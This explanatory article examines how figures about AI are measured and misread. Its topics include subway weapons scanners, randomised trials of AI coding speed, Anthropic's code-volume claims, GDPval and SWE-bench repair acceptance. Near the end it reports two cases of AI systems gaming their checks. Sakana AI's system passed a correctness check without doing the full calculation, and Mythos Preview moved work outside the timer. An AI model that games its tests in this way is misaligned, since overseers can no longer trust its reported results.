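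Freitas and Gharib also tested the agent on ten complex incidents, after removing some of the alarms to see whether it could recover the activity they had revealed. Its precision in this test was 97%. All ten incidents were real attacks, which probably explains some of the difference from its precision in the field, though the test also used a newer model. The agent recovered about two-thirds of the hidden activity. Customers' grades can't reveal activity the agent misses, because customers grade only the alarms that go off.

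### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

Rare targets cause the same problem outside computing. In the summer of 2024, New York's police tested scanners at 20 subway stations from Evolv, a Massachusetts company that uses AI to tell weapons from everyday objects. Fortune (2024) had reported in March that the company had been accused of doctoring software test results to make its scanners look more effective.

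The police published the results in October, after repeated requests from City & State (2024), a magazine about New York politics. The test was meant to find guns, but 2,749 scans over 30 days found none. They found 12 knives and set off 118 false alarms.

Two error rates soon circulated. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gives 4.29%, which is the 118 false alarms divided by all scans. An article from Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College in New York, gives "a false positive rate of 90%", which is the same 118 divided by the 130 total alarms. Both are correct if the scanners detected all 12 knives. They differ by a factor of 21 because they roughly follow the two definitions of a false alarm rate that Erbacher found in research papers.

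With a false-positive rate of 4.3%, at least one rider in 24 would have to carry a gun for half of the alarms to be right. Guns are far rarer than that. If one rider in 10,000 had a gun and the scanners caught every one, the police would stop about 430 people by mistake for each gun they found.

The test was also too small to show whether the scanners can find guns. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would have had about a three in four chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. The police do not know how many weapons the scanners missed, and did not publish how many riders refused a scan. The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, called the pilot "objectively a failure". The figures support that judgment of the test's results, but they do not show how reliably the scanners detect weapons.

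City officials argued that the scanners had kept people from bringing guns into the subway. amNY reports that the police cited the absence of shootings at the test stations. Deterrence is a reasonable aim, and counting the guns found would not measure it. But shootings at any 20 stations are uncommon in a given month, so their absence is weak evidence. The police could have compared the test stations with similar ones over a much longer period.

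The test produced about four false alarms a day, which looks manageable only because the police scanned so few people, about 92 a day across the whole test. At the same rate, one busy station that scanned 20,000 riders a day would have about 860 false alarms, and officers would have to search each person flagged. The Roosevelt House article estimates that two scanners at every station would cost at least $22.6 million a year, not counting officers' pay. When the results came out, the police had not signed a contract with Evolv and were still evaluating the test.

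In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Evolv of deceptive advertising. The FTC said Evolv had claimed without adequate evidence that its scanners detected weapons while ignoring harmless belongings, and that they were more accurate, faster and cheaper to run than metal detectors. The complaint described a 2022 case in which a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. Evolv settled without paying a fine, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims of this kind and to let some of its school customers cancel their contracts.

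The settlement restricts what Evolv can advertise but doesn't establish how many weapons its scanners miss. A school can estimate this without waiting for a real weapon by having staff carry test knives through the scanner. If the scanner detects the knife in all 60 trials, the school can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of such knives. Staff should repeat the test whenever they change the sensitivity setting, and count false alarms on an ordinary morning at the same setting. A less sensitive scanner stops fewer students with laptops but misses more knives, so a detection rate from one setting shouldn't be paired with a false-alarm rate from another.

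## Trials of how much faster programmers work with AI

It is hard to test whether an AI tool makes programmers faster, because programmers choose their own tasks, no two tasks are quite alike, and people who get the tool often start doing different work with it. Researchers have run randomised trials since 2022, and their results range from tasks that took less than half as long with AI to tasks that took a fifth longer.

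### The GitHub Copilot trial

The best-known figure is for Copilot, a GitHub tool that suggests code while a programmer types. GitHub is a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested Copilot in May and June 2022 on 95 freelance programmers, 45 of whom they chose at random to receive it. Everyone had to write a small web server (a program that answers requests for web pages) that passed 12 automatic tests. They could all search the internet, and their pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed.

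Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes for those without it.

Peng and colleagues call this "55.8% faster" and, later in the paper, a "55.8% increase" in productivity. Neither is the same as 55.8% less time. If r is the share of time saved, then

speed multiplier = 1 / (1 − r)

and for r = 0.558 the multiplier is 2.26. Copilot users worked at about 2.3 times the speed of the others, which is 126% faster. Programmers who really were 55.8% faster would have needed 103 minutes, not 71.

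| Change in time per task | Speed multiplier | Change in work per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 19% more | 0.84 | 16% less |
| 10% less | 1.11 | 11% more |
| 20% less | 1.25 | 25% more |
| 55.8% less | 2.26 | 126% more |
| 90% less | 10 | 900% more |

Reading a percentage as time saved or as added speed gives nearly the same result for small savings but very different results for large ones. *Dear Diary* (2024), a paper on a later workplace trial, correctly describes the result as a reduction in programming time, while *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), an economic analysis of Copilot, reports that developers finished the server "55.8% faster". That loose wording, unusually, understates Copilot's benefit.

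The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, or from 1.3 to 9 times the speed. The averages also leave out the 10 people with Copilot and the 15 without it who did not complete the task and survey. A bigger limitation is that nobody had to understand existing code, satisfy a colleague or maintain the result. Peng and colleagues also did not study code quality beyond the 12 tests.

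### Pull requests at real companies

Later trials were closer to ordinary work and found smaller gains. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a randomised trial at Google in which 96 engineers were given one task of the kind they might do at work. Those with AI were about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error.

Other researchers gave AI tools to randomly chosen employees and counted their *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the main version. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes an experiment by Cui and colleagues at three organisations as the largest in a peer-reviewed journal. According to the review, the gain was about half GitHub's figure and was largest among the least experienced developers.

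A 27% rise in pull requests is only about a fifth of the 126% rise in work per hour that the Copilot trial found. Calling the effect "halved" compares that 27% with the trial's 55%, which is a reduction in time per task. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) cites two field experiments that detected no significant change in merged pull requests.

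Programmers can also raise their pull request count, with or without meaning to, by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Timing a fixed task avoids this problem.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, recruited 16 open-source developers for a trial that used real work but fixed each task in advance (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects were ten years old and more than a million lines long.

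Each developer listed repairs and improvements that the project needed and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each task then decided whether the developer could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their own time, including time spent on changes reviewers requested. METR paid them $150 an hour.

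They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. (The raw averages differ by 34%. The AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, going by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% allows for that.)

The developers forecast beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, that means they thought they had spent 80 minutes when they had actually spent 119. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

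Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The developers expected too much from AI.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to offer, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complicated, and developers said AI coped badly with that.
- The AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept.
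- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project does things.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for the AI. They also spent more time writing prompts or doing nothing on screen. Inexperience with the Cursor editor does not seem to explain the slowdown, since developers who had used it before were slowed about as much. With only 16 developers, though, the evidence on causes is much weaker than the evidence for the slowdown, and Becker and colleagues call it speculative.

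They also warned against applying the result everywhere. AI could still greatly speed up work on a small new project or in code the programmer has never seen, which is roughly what Peng and colleagues had tested.

### What programmers' own estimates are worth

Peng and colleagues had asked their participants for estimates too, and those were wrong in the opposite direction:

| Trial | Programmers' estimate of speed with AI | Measured speed with AI |
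|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 2022 | 1.35 times | 2.26 times |
| METR, 2025 | 1.25 times | 0.84 times |

Programmers' estimates of how much AI helped are almost the same across the trials, while the measured speeds differ by a factor of 2.7. In the Copilot trial, the control group did the task without Copilot, watched a one-minute video about it, and then estimated how much it would have helped. Their average estimate was 35%, the same as that of the programmers who had used it. The estimates seem to reflect what programmers generally expect of AI much more than what they remember of the work.

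The developers in METR's study forecast fairly well which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But a programmer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way.

If staff say in a survey that an AI tool saves them a quarter of their time, it may actually have doubled their speed or slowed them down. A manager can still use a survey to learn how the work feels. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study that surveyed engineers, 51% of those who used AI agents reported a lower mental load and 31% a higher one.

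Time savings are also hard to estimate when AI changes which work gets done. About a quarter of the engineers who described work they had done only because of an agent mentioned tasks they would otherwise have postponed or passed on. One was a problem that "would otherwise take weeks so we would never have picked it up". Counting that as weeks saved would be wrong because nobody would have spent those weeks, but the solution should still count for something if it was useful.

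### When developers would not work without AI

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the attempt went badly. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. Among the original ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new developers, they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

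People soon repeated the numbers without their confidence intervals. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that presented them as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR (2026) had called the data an unreliable signal, mainly because fewer people were willing to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off some others. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

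Holding tasks back from a trial can hide most of a real gain. Suppose a developer has 20 tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for eight of them but saves nothing on the other 12. The whole list takes 40 hours without AI and 32 with it, a saving of 20%. If the developer holds back four of the eight tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to 12.5%. If they hold back all eight, it falls to zero.

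For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. It believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. Agents also made time harder to measure, because some developers worked on an unrelated task while the agent ran.

The 2025 trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant writes that he did not submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He could believe that AI had slowed him down in early 2025, but found it much harder to believe that the models released a few months later would.

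The average speed-up hides differences between tasks and developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimates a 6% speed-up overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained most. That last figure is the highest of the 57 developers' estimates, so some of it is luck.

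### A trial in which everyone has AI

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids the recruitment problem, because nobody has to work without AI. Every participant had the same task, to shorten the running time of a script that further trains a language model. They had eight hours of active work and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times, or 45% less time.

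This is a large gain between two models from the same company. But it comes from a single task that suits AI well, since an agent can change the script, time it and try again. The pilot also cannot show how much faster people are with Fable 5 than with no AI. Multiplying the 1.8 by the gain from METR's earlier trial (18% less time, or 1.22 times the speed) would give 2.2, but nobody has measured that combined gain. The two trials had different tasks, and the 1.22 is based on ten people.

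### What companies' records show

Researchers have also studied AI agents using company-wide records. These studies are much larger than the trials and cover ordinary work, but the programmers or firms chose when to start using AI, so the comparisons are less reliable.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues at Microsoft studied the company's rollout of two agents in early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They used the output of engineers who had neither tool to estimate what early adopters would have done without the agents. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than this estimate, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain was still 20% in March and April. To check the method, they applied it as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, before most people had the agents, and found no effect, as a sound method should. The engineers already had Copilot in their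 editors, so 24% is the gain from adding agents to older AI.

In the same study, engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks when they did not, and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. The paper reports the gain with Copilot CLI as 2.2 times the gain with Claude Code. For every 100 pull requests merged without either tool, that is about 125 with Copilot CLI and 111 with Claude Code, so output with Copilot CLI was 1.12 times as high as with Claude Code. Different engineers used each tool, and the researchers disclose that Microsoft owns the company that makes Copilot CLI.

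*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company had almost reached the target by April 2026. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with further use. After allowing for changes that affected everybody in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its former level, so part of the increase probably had other causes. The extra pull requests were larger, which suggests that staff did not raise their numbers by splitting up their work.

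Because the additional code had to be reviewed, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and more reviewers approved changes without comment. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, so the thinner reviews had not caused visible damage by the end of the study.

More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms and found that agents increased the number of pull requests by 23%. The number of finished work items did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar pattern in a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, where coding activity rose by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the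 number of releases by 30%. An announcement based on that study could accurately claim either up to 2.8 times as much coding activity or 1.3 times as many releases.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things:

| Study | AI tool | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Code suggestions, 2022 | No AI | Time for one small new program | 56% less |
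| Becker and colleagues | Editor with AI, early 2025 | No AI | Time for tasks in familiar old projects, with review | 19% more |
| METR's follow-up | Agents, late 2025 | No AI | Time for self-chosen tasks | 4% to 18% less, unreliable |
| METR's pilot | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Human hours to reach a set result | 45% less |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Agents, early 2026 | Older AI tools | Merged pull requests | 24% more |
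| Chen and Stratton | Agents | Firms without agents yet | Finished work items | No significant rise |

Only the METR trial of 2025 clearly timed the changes that reviewers asked for. None of the timed trials counted the reviewer's own time or followed the code long enough to count later repairs. A tool that halves drafting time but doubles review time could therefore look very good in the first row of the table and poor in the last.

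Neither the 55.8% nor the 19% applies to current tools. In 2022, Copilot suggested code and the programmer did the rest. METR's developers in 2025 had better models but still had a lot to correct. Today's agents run commands, edit many files and test their own work. Anthropic has already replaced Fable 5, the stronger model in METR's pilot. Programmers' refusal to give up AI for $50 an hour doesn't prove that it speeds them up, because people also like tools that make work less tiring, but it would be odd if the tools still slowed most of them down.

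Becker and colleagues attributed the 2025 slowdown partly to the size of old projects and the developers' familiarity with them. Part of that explanation has held up better than the figure they measured. With data running to April 2026, a study by He and colleagues still found large gains in newer parts of the company's code and hardly any in the old parts. Better models may have removed the slowdown without making the gains equal everywhere.

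### What one team can expect

Programmers also spend time in meetings, on design and on reviewing other people's work. If a team spends a share c of its time writing code, and AI multiplies the speed of that part by m, then

overall speed multiplier = 1 / (1 − c + c/m)

Suppose a team spends 40% of its week writing code and AI makes that part 2.26 times as fast, as in the Copilot trial. The team becomes 1.29 times as fast overall. If reviewing takes another 10% of the week and doubles because there is more code to read, the multiplier falls to 1.14. Even if writing code took no time, the multiplier could not exceed 1.67 unless AI also sped up the other work.

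A manager whose team builds new products can reasonably expect more from AI than one whose team maintains a fifteen-year-old payroll system that it knows by heart. In both cases it makes sense to plan for extra review before the pull requests arrive. But the published studies cannot supply a number for a particular team, and most teams already use some AI, so the practical question is usually whether a new tool is better than the current one. A team can test that on its own work:

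1. Each programmer lists the next few weeks' tasks, each small enough to finish in a day, and writes down how long it should take. They list everything, including tasks they would hate to do with the old tool.
2. Someone flips a coin for each task to decide between the old tool and the new one. Nobody may swap or drop a task after the flip.
3. Programmers log the minutes they actively work on each task, leaving out time when an agent runs by itself. Reviewers log their minutes too, without knowing which tool produced the code.
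4. A month after the last task, the team adds the time spent repairing each change.
5. The manager divides the actual time by the forecast for each task and compares the averages for the two tools.

Before step 5, it is worth asking the programmers how much faster they think the new tool made them. The manager can compare their answers with the measured result to judge how far to trust the next survey.

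The test needs enough tasks to separate a real saving from luck. METR's 246 tasks gave an interval from 2% to 39%. If a team's tasks vary as much as METR's did, these are the numbers it would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real saving:

| Real saving in time | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 25 |
| 30% | about 95 |
| 20% | about 240 |
| 10% | about 1,100 |

Eight programmers who each finish four tasks a week would complete 95 tasks in three weeks and 240 in seven and a half. They would need most of a year to detect a 10% time saving, and by then the vendor would have replaced the model. If a three-week test shows no clear difference, the new tool may still be slightly faster, but the team can safely choose based on price and the programmers' preference.

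## Claims of 45 times more code and work done 100 times faster

Companies that sell AI also report how much it helps their own staff, and those figures are far larger than any in the trials. The largest recent one comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US stock market regulator before selling shares to the public. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports its main claims about programming. In the three months to 30 September 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

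### What the 45 counts

Montoro points out that Anthropic does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. Anthropic also doesn't say what share of Claude's code goes into use without human changes. An amended version of the filing, quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), describes the measure as the average daily volume of code added to the company's codebase, so the measure probably counts lines.

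A count of lines of code doesn't measure their value, their defects, the time people spend reviewing them or how many are deleted a month later. An engineer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 50 clear ones improves the program but adds only 50 lines to the count.

The baseline is missing too. If an engineer added 50 lines a day in 2024, the figure is now at least 2,250. A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour would need seven and a half hours to read that, so people are probably not reading all of it as carefully as they used to. Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change. According to *When AI builds itself*, an earlier Anthropic post on AI's part in its own development, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai, all of which human engineers had missed.

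The 45-fold increase in code is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude writes more than 90% of it. People typed nearly all of Anthropic's code in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code in the latest quarter, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024. That is hard to believe, since engineers increasingly direct and review, according to the filing. For handwritten code to have stayed level, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. Either "more than 90%" is a large understatement or the two figures count different things.

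The choice of what to count has changed Anthropic's numbers before. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Redwood estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged into the codebase, but closer to 90% if the count included any useful code, such as single-use scripts.

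The growth since then has been uneven. Anthropic's code output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, and the table compares later quarters with that level:

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with before 2025 | Compared with the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.5 times | |
| January to March 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.3 times |
| April to June 2026 | 8 times | 1.4 times |
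| July to September 2026 | over 45 times | over 5.6 times |

Anthropic's engineers had stronger models by the summer, so some of the last jump is surely real. But the first three figures come from Anthropic's blog post and the last from the filing, and the two sources may not count code or engineers in the same way. A few people can also raise an average steeply. If nine of ten engineers still produced 8 times the old volume and the tenth used agents to produce 378 times, the average would be 45 times.

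News reports often presented increases in code volume as increases in productivity. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports a 45-fold rise in productivity in its headline. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* lists the earlier eightfold figure under "productivity gains". Anthropic had written that this figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

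More code can also bring more failures. Honeycomb, a software company, reported that its merged changes on a busy weekday rose from about 30 to about 74, while AI's share of new code rose from almost nothing to more than 80%. Incidents rose roughly in proportion to the number of changes. If the same pattern held at a company whose code volume grew 45-fold, it would have to make each change far safer to keep incidents level.

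### Amdahl's law

Anthropic had published a much smaller estimate in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Technical staff reported that they were about four times as productive with the model as with no AI. From this, Anthropic estimated that its overall progress in AI was less than twice as fast.

The formula in the previous section for a team that spends part of its week writing code is known as Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that the part of a calculation that can't be divided among processors limits how much adding processors can speed it up. If 30% of the work becomes 45 times as fast and the other 70% takes as long as before, the whole becomes 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/45), or 1.4 times as fast.

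| Share of the work that speeds up | 4 times as fast | 45 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 8.3 | 10 |

In the top row, raising the speed of coding from 4 times to 45 times adds about a tenth to the overall gain. We can also use the law to check the staff survey. Faster coding alone could make people four times as productive only if writing code had taken up at least three-quarters of their time. If it hadn't, either AI also helps them with other work or they overestimated their gains.

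Anthropic says limited computing power is the main reason its progress lags behind its staff's productivity. Researchers have to test promising ideas at scale, and someone who now writes the code for an experiment in ten minutes instead of a day still waits just as long for chips. Returns also diminish, so doubling the number of researchers or their speed would produce much less than twice the progress.

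Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the fourfold gain that staff reported. If progress grows as a power of productivity, the exponent is about 0.19 (40 to the power 0.19 is 2), and a fourfold productivity gain yields about 1.3 times the progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested an exponent of roughly 0.55, which would make progress 2.1 times as fast for the same fourfold gain. Anthropic's conclusion that progress was less than twice as fast therefore depends at least as much on the exponent as on the survey, and the company did not publish the calculation behind it.

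The fourfold figure is an estimate by people who like the tool. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, though it found a gain of several times plausible. Anthropic also investigated several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real but was smaller than people first thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

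Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic put such work at 27% of what Claude assisted with. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful but did not save four years of work because, as with the postponed tasks in the previous section, nobody would otherwise have done them.

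### From lines of code to research output

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code implied. Kwa (2026) uses a standard economic model in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else the researcher does, such as thinking and running experiments. If people spent half of their time coding before AI, and divide their time sensibly now, then

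researcher's output multiplier = M^0.5

where M is the multiplier for code. For M = 8 the result is 2.8.

Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5, but he gives three reasons the true figure could be below two. First, AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who were allowed AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task, and dividing the 8 by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4. Second, people make things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a program at METR that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Third, they may write code because it has become fun. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

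The unknown quantity in such a model is how easily extra code can take the place of a researcher's other work. By luck it hardly matters when M is close to 7.4, so Kwa could get a fairly precise answer from 8. It matters a great deal at 45, as the same equations show:

| Can more code replace other work? | Output multiplier if code is up 8 times | Output multiplier if code is up 45 times |
|---|---|---|
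| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 2.9 | 12.2 |

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace another. The larger multiplier is therefore less informative. Even before any allowance for wordy or useless code, it is consistent with a researcher getting either four or twelve times as much done.

### The estimate in November

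The April estimate is now out of date. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company announced, in a second amendment to its filing, that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

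Five days earlier, METR had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. On the same day, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that an independent group had found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before.

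"Twice as fast as a year ago" and "twice as fast as without AI" are different comparisons. Kwa estimates that Anthropic's computing power grows threefold a year and that this alone speeds up research about 1.6 times, which would leave a factor of only about 1.2 for everything else. But Anthropic was already using AI a year ago, so a comparison with last year leaves out whatever AI had contributed by then. Outsiders cannot separate these effects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

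### OpenAI's 100 times faster and cheaper

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a benchmark of tasks such as legal briefs, engineering drawings and nursing care plans, drawn from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote and completed the tasks, and other professionals compared their work with the models' without knowing which was which. OpenAI announced that the best models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the experts. It immediately added that these figures covered only the models' running time and price, not the human work of checking and using the results.

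The accompanying paper includes that work. An expert took 404 minutes on the average task and would have cost $361. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes, 90 times less than the expert, and graders rated its work as good as the expert's or better about 39% of the time. Suppose an expert reviews each attempt and does the task from scratch when the attempt is not good enough. With w for the share of good attempts, the average time is

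model time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time

This comes to 4.5 + 109 + 247, or about 360 minutes, against 404 without AI. The speed multiplier is 1.12. The paper also considers an expert who keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough:

| GPT-5 compared with an expert | Model alone | Review, then redo failures by hand | Review, then retry until one is good |
|---|---|---|---|
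| Speed | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |
| Cost | 474 times cheaper | 1.18 times cheaper | 1.63 times cheaper |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes a model that fails a task has the same chance of succeeding on its next attempt. Some tasks are too hard for the model, and the expert would then review one bad attempt after another.

The model's speed hardly matters in these calculations. If GPT-5 had answered instantly, the second column would show 1.13 instead of 1.12. The success rate matters much more. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, at more than 11 times their speed. That multiplier is much lower than GPT-5's 90, but with the same review time, GPT-5.2 would make the expert about 1.5 times as fast overall, compared with 1.12 times for GPT-5.

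If someone spends 109 minutes reviewing each result, the multiplier cannot exceed 3.7, even with a model that never fails. A firm that wants a higher multiplier has to shorten the review, for instance by checking only the report figures that the client will rely on. The firm can easily measure how long this takes by timing the review of a few dozen documents.

### Code that passes the tests

Code review takes time partly because passing the tests is not enough. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real fault from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on its repair. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects whether they would accept 296 repairs written by AI. To allow for strict or inconsistent reviewers, METR mixed in 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only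 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests.

An agent that scores 80% on the benchmark would therefore produce about 40 acceptable repairs for every 100 faults. Reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the fault. The study covered models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The agents had only one try, whereas a human programmer would revise the code after comments from the maintainer, so many of the rejected repairs may have been nearly ready.

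In an earlier METR study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source projects and passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of its work was ready to merge. Code that passed still needed 20 to 30 minutes of a person's work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have taken to do the whole task. By Amdahl's law, a programmer who has to do the last third by hand can become at most three times as fast.

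### Sakana AI's faster GPU code

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced in February 2025 that its AI system could rewrite common machine-learning operations to run 10 to 100 times faster on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. Outside programmers tried the code within days, and one found that a program advertised as far faster was about three times slower than the ordinary version.

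Sakana's AI had found a flaw in the software that checked its work. By reusing memory, a program could sometimes pass the correctness check without doing the full calculation. Sakana acknowledged the error, corrected its test and promised to revise its paper. A programmer who saw a routine operation run 100 times faster than code that specialists had tuned for years should have first suspected an error in the measurement.

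Models still exploit such flaws, and developers can catch them doing it. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a script that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the script run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times. In some attempts, Mythos Preview moved the calculation into a part of the program that ran outside the timer. Anthropic checked every attempt for cheating, threw out the invalid ones and had people confirm the best scores. The 52 is therefore a sound measure of the speedup of one script, but neither it nor the 45 measures how fast Anthropic does research.

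### Rewriting whole programs

Some very large gains do occur outside the laboratory. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, an Anthropic-owned tool for running JavaScript programs, from the Zig programming language to Rust. Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. The engineer who led that work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. By that estimate, the rebuild was between 3.4 and 6.9 times as fast in calendar time. The saving in hours worked is probably larger, because one person did most of the work with a team's support.

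Bun's rewrite averaged nearly 50,000 lines of code a day. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 160 hours to read one day's output, so the engineers could not have relied on reading it, but they could rely on the tests. Bun's tests are mostly written in TypeScript, a language its users write in, and can run on both the old and new versions. An agent can translate a file, run the tests, see what failed and try again all night without asking anyone.

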